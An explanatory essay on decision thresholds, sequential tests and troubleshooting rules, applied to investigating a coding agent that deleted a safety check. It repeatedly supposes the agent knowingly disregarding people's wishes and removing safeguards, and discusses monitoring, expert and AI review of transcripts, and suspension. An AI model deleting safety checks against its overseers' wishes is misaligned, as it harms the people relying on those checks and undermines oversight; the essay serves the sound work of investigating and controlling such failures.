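A rough calculation can show which guesses matter, even though it can't make them accurate. Whether to pay the expert depends mainly on how common knowing disregard is and how much harm it does. The expert's accuracy matters less because, with the original priors, the review is worth its cost as long as it detects more than about 41% of real cases. The split between incomplete specification and honest mistake hardly affects B, but it determines whether A is worth asking. A company with a limited budget for measurement should therefore start by measuring how common knowing disregard is.

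If a random sample of 60 failures turned up no cases of knowing disregard, that would suggest the true share is below about 5%. In that range, the expert's review is worth no more than 2.7, slightly less than it costs. Investigating 60 failures might therefore be enough to show that routine reviews aren't worthwhile.

A company can also work out what a review is worth when it is unsure of the prior. Suppose it thinks the rate of knowing disregard is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. For a single failure, only the average of 10% enters the calculation, so the review is still worth 8.9 units. Over a long series of failures, it helps to find out which rate is right, because if the rate is 2%, the company can skip the reviews and avoid suspending agents on weak evidence. For Question B alone, knowing the rate in advance would be worth about 2 units per failure.

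Raiffa and Schlaifer held that decision-makers should first pick out the reasonable options by intuition, and use formal methods only in the parts of the analysis where they expect the effort to be worthwhile. An investigator might follow this advice by calculating the value of perfect information first. If that value is less than the cost of the cheapest question, the investigator can stop there.

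## When to ask, when to act and when to leave alone

Repeating the full value-of-information calculation for every failure would be slow, especially when the prior changes from case to case. Pauker and Kassirer found a shortcut for doctors who must choose between treating a patient, testing first and leaving the patient alone. In a 1975 paper, they derived a single cutoff for the probability of disease when no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added a test, which splits the cutoff into two. Once doctors have worked out the cutoffs, they need only the patient's probability of disease to know what to do.

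### The three thresholds

Let p be the probability that a condition is present, B the benefit of acting when it is present, and H the harm of acting when it is absent. The expected gain from acting, compared with not acting, is

p × B − (1 − p) × H.

This is zero when p = H/(H + B), which is the action threshold. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if the benefit is nine times the harm, it is 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain of a lung cancer diagnosis before starting it.

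Now suppose that a test costs c and the doctor acts only if the result is positive. The expected gain from testing, compared with doing nothing, is

p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H − c.

The first term is the benefit from the cases that the test catches, and the second is the harm from false alarms. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the testing threshold:

((1 − specificity) × H + c) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B).

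Setting it equal to the gain from acting at once gives the test-treatment threshold:

(specificity × H − c) / (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B).

These two thresholds create three zones. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because a positive result would change the decision too rarely, if ever, to justify the test. Between the thresholds, the doctor should test and follow the result. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would prevent too little needless treatment to justify the test.

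Some versions of the formulas leave out c, including those in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023). The paper warns, however, that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile for a patient whose probability is only just inside the middle zone.

### Suspending the coding agent

The same reasoning applies to decisions other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the broader term "decision threshold" because doctors also have to decide when to refer a patient to a higher level of care. For the coding agent, the condition is knowing disregard and the action is to suspend the agent. "Leaving alone" means keeping it in service with a guard and some retraining.

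The formulas need a single figure for H, but an agent without knowing disregard could have failed because of either incomplete specification or honest mistake, which have odds of 5 to 4 in the original priors. At those odds, the average loss when knowing disregard is absent is 5.6 with the guard and 40 with suspension, so H is the difference, 34.4. When knowing disregard is present, the loss is 150 with the guard and zero with suspension, so B is 150. The company can ignore the option of rewriting the instruction, because at these odds it is worse than the guard whether or not knowing disregard is present.

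The action threshold is 34.4/184.4, or 18.7%. The expert's review has a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.9 and a cost of 3, so the other two thresholds are

testing threshold = (0.1 × 34.4 + 3) / (0.1 × 34.4 + 0.8 × 150) = 5.2%, and

test-treatment threshold = (0.9 × 34.4 − 3) / (0.9 × 34.4 + 0.2 × 150) = 45.9%.

The 10% prior lies in the middle zone, so the company should ask the expert. If the review were free, that zone would run from 2.8% to 50.8%.

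The result that would change the company's decision varies within the middle zone. Between 5.2% and 18.7%, the company would keep the agent without a review, so only a flag would change its decision. Between 18.7% and 45.9%, it would suspend the agent without a review, so only the absence of a flag would change its decision. The review is most valuable at 18.7%, where the company is indifferent between keeping and suspending the agent. There it is worth 19.6, or almost five hours of skilled work on the earlier scale, so a review that cost more would never be worthwhile.

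The next table shows how the thresholds move when one of the losses changes.

| Change | Testing threshold | Action threshold | Test-treatment threshold | Best choice at a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 18.7% | 45.9% | Ask the expert |
| Needless suspension loses 20 instead of 40 | 3.7% | 8.8% | 23.3% | Ask the expert |
| Needless suspension loses 10 | 2.86% | 2.88% | 2.94% | Suspend at once |
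| A missed case loses 300 instead of 150 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 30.8% | Ask the expert |
| A missed case loses 75 | 10.2% | 31.5% | 60.9% | Keep the agent, with the guard |

All three thresholds fall when a needless suspension loses less or a missed case loses more. If a needless suspension loses only 10, perhaps because another agent can take over the work, the middle zone almost disappears, because there is little point in losing 3 to avoid a loss of 10. The action threshold also matters when no expert is available. In that case, the company should keep the agent under the original losses but suspend it if a needless suspension loses 20.

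### Limits of the model and some repairs

The model compares two actions for one condition, but a doctor may be choosing between several diseases. De Rooij and colleagues describe a patient with a 5% chance of tuberculosis whose symptoms fit another disease better. The doctor should probably pursue the other disease first, even if 5% is above the threshold for treating tuberculosis. They think the calculation could account for competing diagnoses, but that doing so is not trivial.

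With the coding agent too, an answer about one explanation can move the thresholds for another. Suppose the developer says that removing the check was acceptable. The odds of incomplete specification against honest mistake change from 5:4 to 5:1, and rewriting the instruction becomes a serious option. If the company can ask nothing more, it should rewrite the instruction when the probability of knowing disregard is below 9.1%, add the guard between 9.1% and 17.4%, and suspend the agent above that. The developer's answer lowers that probability to 4%, so the company should rewrite the instruction.

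The basic model also assumes treatment works. Suspending one agent may not help if other copies are still running, or if its replacement uses the same model. If suspension prevents the harm only 70% of the time, B falls from 150 to 105 and the action threshold rises from 18.7% to 24.7%. The threshold rises further if a failed treatment leaves the patient worse off, as failed surgery can. Doctors can sometimes test for this risk separately. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* gives the example of lung function tests before an operation. Similarly, a company could check where else the model is running before it relies on suspension.

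*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* is mainly about people who dislike being unsure of the probabilities. It finds that when the probability of disease is uncertain, they should test more readily if they would otherwise leave the patient untreated, and less readily if they would otherwise treat. A company that distrusts its 10% prior and would otherwise keep the agent therefore has another reason to ask the expert.

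A less obvious error is to count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, use a trial of a blood thinner in patients who had already had a clot. Without the drug, 7.1% had another clot, and with it 1.3% did, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug also caused major bleeding in 4.8%. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the original formula gives a threshold of

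0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) = 83%,

which is far higher than anything doctors use. The mistake is that the "disease" here is a new clot. The chance of a new clot is already in the formula as the 7.1%, and the doctor then multiplies the benefit by the probability of a new clot again. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the disease as certain, since every patient has had a clot, and calculate a threshold for the risk of another one. That threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. It falls to 4.4% for a patient who considers a bleed three-quarters as bad as a clot.

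An investigator could make the same mistake with the coding agent. Suppose the loss of 150 represents a 30% chance that an agent with knowing disregard will cause a loss of 500. If the investigator defines the condition as "this agent will cause a serious loss" and gives that a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 10% of 500, or 50. Multiplying 10% by 150 gives only 15, because it counts the 30% twice. The investigator can avoid this by defining knowing disregard by what the agent recognised when it acted, instead of by what it does later.

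Finally, the formulas treat every test as having a yes-or-no result, but some tests are graded. For example, the expert might give one of four verdicts instead of a flag. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), shows that the formulas make such tests look less useful than they are. The best cutoff for a positive result depends on the prior, but the formulas hold it fixed, which makes the middle zone too narrow.

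| Expert's verdict | Probability if there was knowing disregard | Probability otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Weak signs | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Unclear | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Clearly innocent | 0.05 | 0.60 |

If the expert flags both strong and weak signs, the sensitivity and specificity are 0.8 and 0.9, as before. Under the rule in *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, the company should act on any verdict whose likelihood ratio is above (1 − p)/p × H/B. At a prior of 10%, this threshold is 2.1, so weak signs, with a ratio of 3.3, are enough to justify suspending the agent. At 5%, only strong signs are enough. At 50%, the company should suspend the agent unless the transcript looks clearly innocent. These flexible cutoffs widen the middle zone from 5.2%–45.9% to 4.4%–62.7%. A graded verdict probably takes the expert no more time than a flag, so companies have little reason to discard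 the grades.

### Whether doctors follow the model

Doctors' thresholds seem to move in the direction the model predicts. In a study that de Rooij and colleagues review, doctors chose whether to test, treat or do neither for invented patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The action threshold inferred from their choices was 79.6% for a stable hospital patient but 3.4% for an unstable one, who would have more to lose from a missed diagnosis.

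The level of the thresholds is harder to reconcile with the model. When researchers asked doctors directly, most said they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20–50%, while calculations based on illness and death put the threshold at about 2–3%. In a Rwandan study of 28 clinicians, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the clinicians' own figure was 52.5%. Clinicians may dislike causing a death through needless treatment more than failing to prevent one. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that the calculations may also be incomplete, because they leave out the burden that mass overtreatment would place on poor health systems. If so, the doctors' thresholds might be closer to correct than the calculated ones.

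A company that compared its managers' decisions with the formula would face the same ambiguity. A manager who refuses to suspend an agent at a probability of 40% may be reasoning badly, or may know about a downside of suspension that nobody included in H.

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the model on 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians. In three versions of a case, the patient had a 50% chance of a clot in the lung, while the benefits and harms of treatment varied. All participants chose treatment when the threshold was low, 98% did in the base case and 39% did when the threshold was high. For a leukaemia case, the figures were 88%, 66% and 20%. The calculation favoured treatment in all six versions. Many participants were therefore more cautious than the model, even though the instructions for the first version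 of each case had told them the probability above which treatment was justified.

A model that combined the calculated threshold with intuition and anticipated regret fitted the decisions better than the original model. That isn't very surprising, since it drew partly on each participant's own ratings of regret, which the original model didn't use. The new model may describe doctors' decisions well, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to what they should do.

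Doctors can also misjudge the probability they compare with the threshold. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used machine learning to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack, and found that doctors tested many low-risk patients who didn't benefit, while failing to test many high-risk ones. A testing threshold that was too high or too low would not easily explain both errors. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) infers doctors' thresholds from the treatments they recommend, without asking them for probabilities. A company could try this with its past decisions to suspend agents, though it would need many more than most companies have made. All this evidence comes from medicine, and it doesn't show where people who manage AI systems set their thresholds.

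### When to stop repeating a question

The 1980 formulas assume that only one test is left, so a company that uses them can stop testing too early. After one expert flags the transcript, the probability of knowing disregard is 47%, just above the test-treatment threshold, so the formula favours suspending the agent immediately. But if two more independent experts are available, the company could ask one, suspend the agent if that expert also flags the transcript, and otherwise let the last expert decide. This would reduce the expected loss, including the cost of the reviews, from 21.2 to 13.9.

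Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a general rule for stopping, the sequential probability ratio test. An investigator compares two hypotheses, such as knowing disregard and its absence, and multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the answers received so far. Before starting, the investigator chooses α, the acceptable chance of wrongly concluding that there was knowing disregard, and β, the acceptable chance of missing it. These set the two boundaries:

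upper boundary = (1 − β)/α, and lower boundary = β/(1 − α).

The investigator concludes that there was knowing disregard if the running ratio reaches the upper boundary, and that there wasn't if it reaches the lower one. While the ratio is between the boundaries, the investigator asks again. The formulas are approximate because a single answer can move the ratio well past a boundary.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105. Each flag from an independent expert multiplies the ratio by 8, and each review without a flag multiplies it by 0.22.

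| Answers so far | Running ratio | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8 | Ask again |
| Two flags | 64 | Conclude that there was knowing disregard |
| One review without a flag | 0.22 | Ask again |
| Two reviews without a flag | 0.05 | Conclude that there wasn't |
| One of each | 1.8 | Ask again |
| Two flags and one without | 14.2 | Ask again |
| One flag and two without | 0.40 | Ask again |

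This sequential test needs an average of 2.8 experts if there was knowing disregard and 2.5 if there wasn't. Its error rates are about 1.5% for false alarms and 5.4% for missed cases, both below the limits. A fixed panel that decided by majority would need five experts to do about as well. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test often saves at least half the observations that a fixed sample would need.

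The proof covers only two precisely stated hypotheses. If the truth lies between them, the test can take longer than one with a fixed sample size. For example, if an agent had a vague sense that someone could object, experts might flag its transcript 40% of the time, when the two hypotheses predict 10% and 80%. Their answers would then keep moving the ratio up and down.

The investigator also has to account for any dependence between answers when calculating the ratio. If the second expert copies the first expert's answer half the time, two flags have a combined ratio of 13, not 64. That is below the upper boundary, so the investigator should continue.

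Wald's boundaries depend on error rates alone, so they can lead to the wrong action if the investigator ignores the prior. With a prior of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the probability of knowing disregard to 67%, which easily justifies suspension. With a prior of 1%, the same ratio raises it to only 15%, which is below the action threshold. A company that rarely sees knowing disregard should therefore set a higher upper boundary.

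### Trying a remedy

Instead of asking another question, a doctor can try a treatment and see whether the patient improves. *Diagnosis using “test of treatment”* (Glasziou, Rose and colleagues, 2009) recommends this when one diagnosis is highly probable but not certain, the treatment works for most people who have the disease, and the doctor can measure the result soon. This approach suits chronic or recurring conditions better than acute ones, so a coding agent that fixes builds every day is a good candidate. The company could rewrite the instruction, which takes little effort, and see whether the agent still deletes safety checks.

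In medicine, these trials are often weak evidence. Doctors sometimes give an acid-suppressing drug to find out whether a patient has reflux disease. Glasziou and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 78% and specificity of 54% across five trials, so relief has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. *Emerging dilemmas in the diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* describes a study in which the drug relieved 69% of patients with the disease and 51% of those without it.

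One reason is that many patients would have improved anyway. Doctors who suspect tuberculosis often prescribe ordinary antibiotics, which have little effect on it, and take an improvement as evidence against tuberculosis. Divala, Corbett and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis*, randomly assigned 1,583 adults with a cough to one of two antibiotics or to no immediate antibiotic. Among those whose sputum showed no tuberculosis, 89% of those given either antibiotic felt better by the eighth day, as did 79% of those given none.

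A language model can behave differently each time it runs, so an agent can seem to have recovered when nothing about it has changed. Suppose an agent deletes the check in 30% of runs. After a useless change to the instruction, a single rerun would still look like a success 70% of the time. Ten runs in a row without a deletion would happen by chance only 3% of the time. Investigators also usually start with a run that went unusually badly, so the next run is likely to be better whatever they do. *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect* lists this effect (regression to the mean) and unnoticed treatments among the causes of improvement after a dummy treatment. For an agent, an unnoticed treatment might be a software update on the same day as the new instruction.

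Doctors can reduce these errors by withdrawing the treatment and starting it again. Glasziou and colleagues describe a patient who suspected that an asthma drug was making their asthma worse. Doctors confirmed this with three periods on the drug and three on a placebo. Doctors can also compare treatments in parallel, as they did for a patient with a nail disease by putting vitamin E on some fingernails and using the others for comparison. A company can do this more easily by running many copies of the agent from the same starting point, some with the old instruction and some with the new one. Other copies could receive a kind of placebo, an instruction as long as the new one that doesn't mention safety checks. Someone who doesn't know which version each copy received should judge the results.

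Even a perfectly controlled trial may not identify the cause, because one remedy can work for several causes. A new instruction to keep all safety checks would fill a gap in the specification and correct an agent that thought the check was obsolete. It might also restrain an agent that had known about the objection all along. For example, the agent might keep the check after the change with a probability of 0.95 if the specification was incomplete, 0.7 if it had made an honest mistake and 0.6 if it had knowingly disregarded the objection.

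| | Incomplete specification | Honest mistake | Knowing disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The agent keeps the check | 58% | 34% | 7% |
| The agent deletes it again | 14% | 65% | 22% |

If the remedy works, the probability of knowing disregard stays above the testing threshold, so the expert's review is still worthwhile. If it fails, the probabilities change much more. In general, the more causes a remedy works for, the less we can infer from its success about which one was present.

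A similar problem arises when there are several causes at once. Divala, Fielding and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and specificity of using trial-of-antibiotics versus sputum mycobacteriology*, point out that a patient with tuberculosis may also have another bacterial infection. Antibiotics can clear that infection and make the patient feel better while the tuberculosis remains. Likewise, rewriting a vague instruction could stop the deletions but leave the agent just as willing to disregard people's wishes on some other task.

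A narrower remedy makes a better test. For example, the company could tell the agent what the check protects against, without telling it to keep the check. That should help an agent that had misunderstood the check's purpose, but give no new information to one that already knew. If the deletions stopped, that would be evidence for an honest mistake over knowing disregard. The company should run the test on copies of the agent that can't reach real systems, because an agent that did know better could otherwise do more damage.

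## Choosing a sequence of questions

Wald's test repeats one kind of question until the evidence is strong enough. A company investigating its coding agent can ask two different questions, so it also has to decide which to ask first and whether the other is still worth asking after it has the answer. A complete plan states what to do after every possible answer.

### The two questions in order

The table compares six plans for the coding-agent example. Each one ends with whichever remedy has the lowest expected loss after the answers received.

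| Plan | Average cost of asking | Expected loss from the remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask the developer (A) only | 1 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Ask the expert (B) only | 3 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| Ask both, whatever the answers | 4 | 9.14 | 13.14 |
| Ask A first, and B only after a "no" | 2.5 | 10.58 | 13.08 |
| Ask B first, and A only if the expert flags nothing | 3.83 | 9.14 | 12.97 |

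The best plan starts with the expert. If the expert flags the transcript, the company should suspend the agent whatever the developer says, so asking the developer would waste 1 unit. If the expert doesn't flag it, the probability of knowing disregard falls to 2.4%, and rewriting the instruction becomes much less risky. The company should then use the developer's answer to choose between rewriting the instruction and adding a guard. At that point the answer is worth 2.4 units, compared with 1.4 without the expert's review.

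The developer's answer changes the value of the expert's review even more. The review is worth 16.0 after a "no" but only 2.9 after a "yes", which is slightly less than it costs. A company that asks the developer first should therefore pay for the expert's review only if the answer is "no".

The two best plans differ by just 0.11 units, or less than two minutes of skilled work on the earlier scale. If the expert's review took 49 minutes instead of 45, starting with the developer would be better. Nobody can estimate the inputs that precisely, so the company could reasonably choose the order on other grounds. Starting with the expert prevents the developer's reaction from influencing the review, though starting with the developer may be quicker if the expert is busy. Most of the saving comes from including the expert, in either order.

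### What looking one step ahead can miss

The method that Dong and colleagues tested on language models calculates the value of each question as if it were the last one. It still produces the best plan for the coding agent, which is to start with the expert and then ask the developer only if there is no flag.

The method can fail when an answer is useful only together with another. Suppose the probability of knowing disregard is 2%, and two independent experts can each do a quick review that costs 1 and is as accurate as Question B. One flag raises the probability only to 14%, so the first review has no value by itself, and an investigator who looks one step ahead will not ask for it. But a second flag would raise it to 57%, and the company would then suspend the agent. Consulting the second expert only if the first raises a flag costs 1.11 on average and reduces the expected loss by 1.58,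 so this plan is worth following.

Looking two steps ahead would solve this case, but a similar case with three experts would require looking three steps ahead. An investigator can partly guard against this problem by checking whether the strongest plausible series of answers would change the remedy. If it would, the first question may be worth asking even if it has no value on its own.

### When a check settles each cause

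The problem is much easier if each cause has its own check that shows for certain whether that cause is the right one. In research on repairing faulty devices, Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1995) published a rule for this case, which is to check the causes in order of probability divided by cost, starting with the highest ratio. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) restates and extends the rule.

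Suppose that checks for incomplete specification, honest mistake and knowing disregard cost 10, 2 and 1. With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the ratios are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1. The investigator should check for an honest mistake first, then knowing disregard, then incomplete specification. The second check is necessary 60% of the time and the third 50% of the time, so the average cost is

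2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6.

Checking the likeliest cause first would cost 10 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 11.1.

To see why the rule works, let R be the probability that the investigator reaches the first of two neighbouring checks, i and j. The expected cost of the two checks is R × Cᵢ + (R − pᵢ) × Cⱼ if i comes first, and R × Cⱼ + (R − pⱼ) × Cᵢ if j comes first. The first sum is smaller exactly when pᵢ/Cᵢ is greater than pⱼ/Cⱼ. Any plan that breaks the rule therefore contains two neighbouring checks that the investigator could swap to save money on average. The cost of the repair doesn't affect the order, because the investigator has to repair the true fault in any case.

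Breese and Heckerman list the assumptions:

- The device is faulty at the start, and exactly one component is responsible.
- The investigator can either inspect a component and know for certain whether it works, or simply replace it and see whether the device recovers.
- No check changes the cost of another.
- The investigator makes no other observations along the way.

Questions A and B don't meet the second condition, because neither answer proves or rules out a cause. Testing a remedy doesn't meet it either if the remedy can work for several causes, as rewriting an instruction can.

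The formula also includes the cost of the last check, which is unnecessary under a strict single-fault assumption. If the investigator has ruled out an honest mistake and knowing disregard, only incomplete specification is left. Skipping the last check would reduce the average cost from 7.6 to 2.6, but the rule then doesn't always give the best order. Suppose there are only two causes, one with a probability of 0.9 and a check that costs 10, and the other with a probability of 0.1 and a check that costs 2. The rule puts the likelier cause first, but checking only the less likely one identifies the cause at a cost of 2. If "none of these" is on the list, elimination is less conclusive and the last check is worth more.

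Breese and Heckerman also allow indirect observations, such as testing the headlights when a car won't start. They add the cost of the observation to the average cost, over its possible results, of then following the ratio rule, and compare the total with the cost of starting the checks immediately. For example, the developer's answer to Question A would reduce the average cost of the three checks from 7.6 to 7.4, but getting the answer costs 1. The total would be 8.4, so the investigator should start the checks immediately.

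An investigator can also change the set-up and observe the result. Someone who can't print over a network might try printing locally. If that works, it rules out many faults in the computer. Breese and Heckerman point out that observations made before such a change may no longer hold after it. They use two linked copies of the probability model, one for each set-up, that share whatever the change doesn't affect. An investigator who gives the coding agent access to the design notes and reruns it needs to take the same care, because the original deletion is evidence about an agent without the notes.

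### Why the best plan is hard to find

Without such a rule, the investigator has to search through possible plans, and their number grows extremely fast. Two yes-or-no questions allow nine plans, counting the option to stop at any point. Three questions allow 244 plans, and five allow about 284 billion. In 1976, Hyafil and Rivest proved that finding the lowest-cost plan for identifying one of many possibilities is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) explains that no fast method can even guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the minimum, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

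These results concern large problems. If the order of the questions doesn't affect the answers, an investigator can work backwards from the end and consider each combination of answers only once. Each question is either unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", so five questions give 243 combinations and ten give 59,049, which a computer can handle easily. Twenty questions give about 3.5 billion, and a shortcut becomes attractive.

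### What greedy methods guarantee

A greedy method always chooses the step with the most immediate benefit per unit of cost. How well it works depends on how benefit is measured. Golovin and colleagues give an example with many equally likely hypotheses, where each test confirms or rules out just one. Suppose a failure has 100 possible explanations, of which 99 call for a new instruction and one calls for suspension. The only question worth asking is whether the explanation that calls for suspension is correct. If benefit is measured by how many explanations a question is expected to eliminate, all 100 questions score equally, and the method could take about 50 questions on average to finish.

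Choosing tests by how much they reveal about which remedy is needed, instead of about the exact explanation, doesn't fully solve the problem. Golovin and colleagues found cases in which this method also costs far more than the best plan, because some tests are useful only together.

One method links every two explanations that need different actions and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out either explanation. The method chooses the question expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost, and it stops when all remaining explanations need the same action.

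In the coding-agent example, the link between incomplete specification and honest mistake has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The links from these two to knowing disregard have weights of 0.05 and 0.04. With the three conclusive checks, the first choice looks like this:

| Check | Cost | Expected weight cut | Weight cut per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
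| Honest mistake | 2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Knowing disregard | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The method checks for an honest mistake first. If that isn't the cause, it checks for knowing disregard and then stops. This plan has an average cost of 2.6, and no other plan has a lower one. The method doesn't link explanations that share a remedy, so it never asks a question that only tells them apart.

Golovin and colleagues gave this guarantee:

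average cost of the greedy plan ≤ (2 ln(1/p_min) + 1) × average cost of the best plan,

where p_min is the smallest prior probability of any explanation. With a smallest prior of 0.1, the greedy plan would cost at most 5.6 times as much as the best one. The guarantee requires that the investigator knows the priors, that each explanation fully determines the answer to every question, and that asking all the questions would be enough to identify the right action. There is also a technical condition that the priors be rational numbers.

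The original proof relied on a general theorem about greedy methods. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in that theorem's proof. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then showed that the theorem is false, along with a weaker version meant to replace it. In its counterexample, the goal is to get one success from four possible tests. Three cost 1 each and can fail, while the fourth costs 3.6 and always succeeds. Two of the three that can fail use separate evidence, and the third overlaps with both. All three look equally good at first, so a greedy method may start with the overlapping one. Its average cost is then 2.88, compared with 2.50 for the best plan, although the theorem implied that the greedy method would be optimal.

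Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022) had already proved a looser bound, which still holds, in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*. For the method of cutting links, it gives a factor of 4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)), which is about 22 when the smallest prior is 0.1. The original factor of 5.6 may still be correct for this method, since the counterexample is to the general theorem, but the original argument doesn't prove it. A worst-case factor of 22 is too loose to help a company plan its reviews. It mainly shows that the greedy plan can't become arbitrarily bad as questions are added.

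Wrong answers are a bigger obstacle. Golovin and colleagues handle them by making a copy of each explanation for each pattern of errors. If exactly one of ten answers is wrong, each explanation has ten copies, the smallest probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and their factor rises from 5.6 to 10.2. The method works only if the explanations differ in enough answers for the investigator to recognise the right one despite the error. Questions A and B don't meet this condition, because any pair of answers is possible under every cause. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that an investigator with noisy tests may be unable to cut all the links even after using every test.

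Cutting links also treats all wrong remedies as equally bad, so it has the same weakness as information gain when one mistake carries a loss of 200 and another a loss of 10. Working backwards is the better choice when there are only a few noisy questions and a table of losses is available.

### Combining cheap AI judgements with human answers

A company could ask a language model to read every transcript and pay experts to read only some of them. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, work out when to use each. Their method, SCALE, decides between two possible values for the share of items with some property, but doesn't diagnose individual failures. For example, it could test whether 10% or 20% of an agent's failures involve knowing disregard.

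The company first collects a fixed number of items. For each item in turn, SCALE queries either a person or the AI. After receiving the AI's report, it may also query a person about the same item. These choices are partly random, with probabilities that depend on which of the two values the evidence so far favours. SCALE stops when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, as in Wald's test. If the items run out first, it uses a conventional test with a fixed sample size to decide.

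People should check the reports where a human answer would provide the most evidence. Ham and colleagues simulated an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity, where the share of items that should be flagged was either 10% or 20%. With those figures, a human answer about a flagged item provides five to seven times as much evidence about which share is correct as an answer about a passed item, because a person who checks a passed item will nearly always agree with the AI under either share.

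Ham and colleagues prove that SCALE keeps both error rates within the chosen limits for any number of items. They also calculate a minimum cost for any method that meets those limits, and prove that SCALE's cost approaches this minimum as the limits become very strict. The proof gives little indication of how close SCALE comes with ordinary limits, so they also ran simulations. The next table compares SCALE with the cheaper of two alternatives, using only people or using only the AI, when both error limits were 1% and an AI judgement cost 1.

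| Cost of a human answer | Saving from SCALE |
|---|---|
| 2 | None (0.15% more expensive) |
| 5 | 19.7% |
| 10 | 36.4% |
| 20 | 21.0% |
| 50 | Almost none |

SCALE uses human answers nearly every time when they are cheap, and relies almost entirely on the AI when they are very expensive. Combining the two helps most when the human cost is between these extremes. At a human cost of 10, SCALE's total cost was 1,093, against 1,718 for people alone and 2,021 for the AI alone. The largest saving, 39.2%, came at the same human cost, with error limits set to 0.01%.

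The proofs assume that people are always right and that items are independent. The main version also assumes that the AI's error rates are known. If they aren't, the company can estimate them from a pilot sample that both the AI and people have judged, though this adds a small chance of error. If an expert misses a fifth of real cases, the company would have to treat the expert's answers as noisy too, and the savings would probably change.

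The same idea can help with a single failure, although Ham and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a language model first reads the coding agent's transcript, at a cost of 0.1 units. It flags 90% of cases of knowing disregard and 30% of other cases, and its errors are independent of the expert's. If the model does not flag the transcript, the expert's review has no value, because even a flag from the expert would leave the probability of knowing disregard at 11%, below the action threshold. If the model flags the transcript, the review is worth 15.8 units. Sending only flagged transcripts to the expert reduces the total expected cost from 14.1, when the expert reads everything, to 11.3. The saving would shrink if the same passages misled both the model and the expert.

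### Machines as diagnosticians

Medicine has the most detailed test of how well language models choose a sequence of questions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or model starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file but reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the file doesn't contain a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" had given away which tests were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found that none had leaked the diagnosis.

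Each test has a price taken from a large American health system. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions in a row. A third model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

The researchers tested ordinary models and their own system, MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. The first doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and the second chooses the tests that best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

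| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

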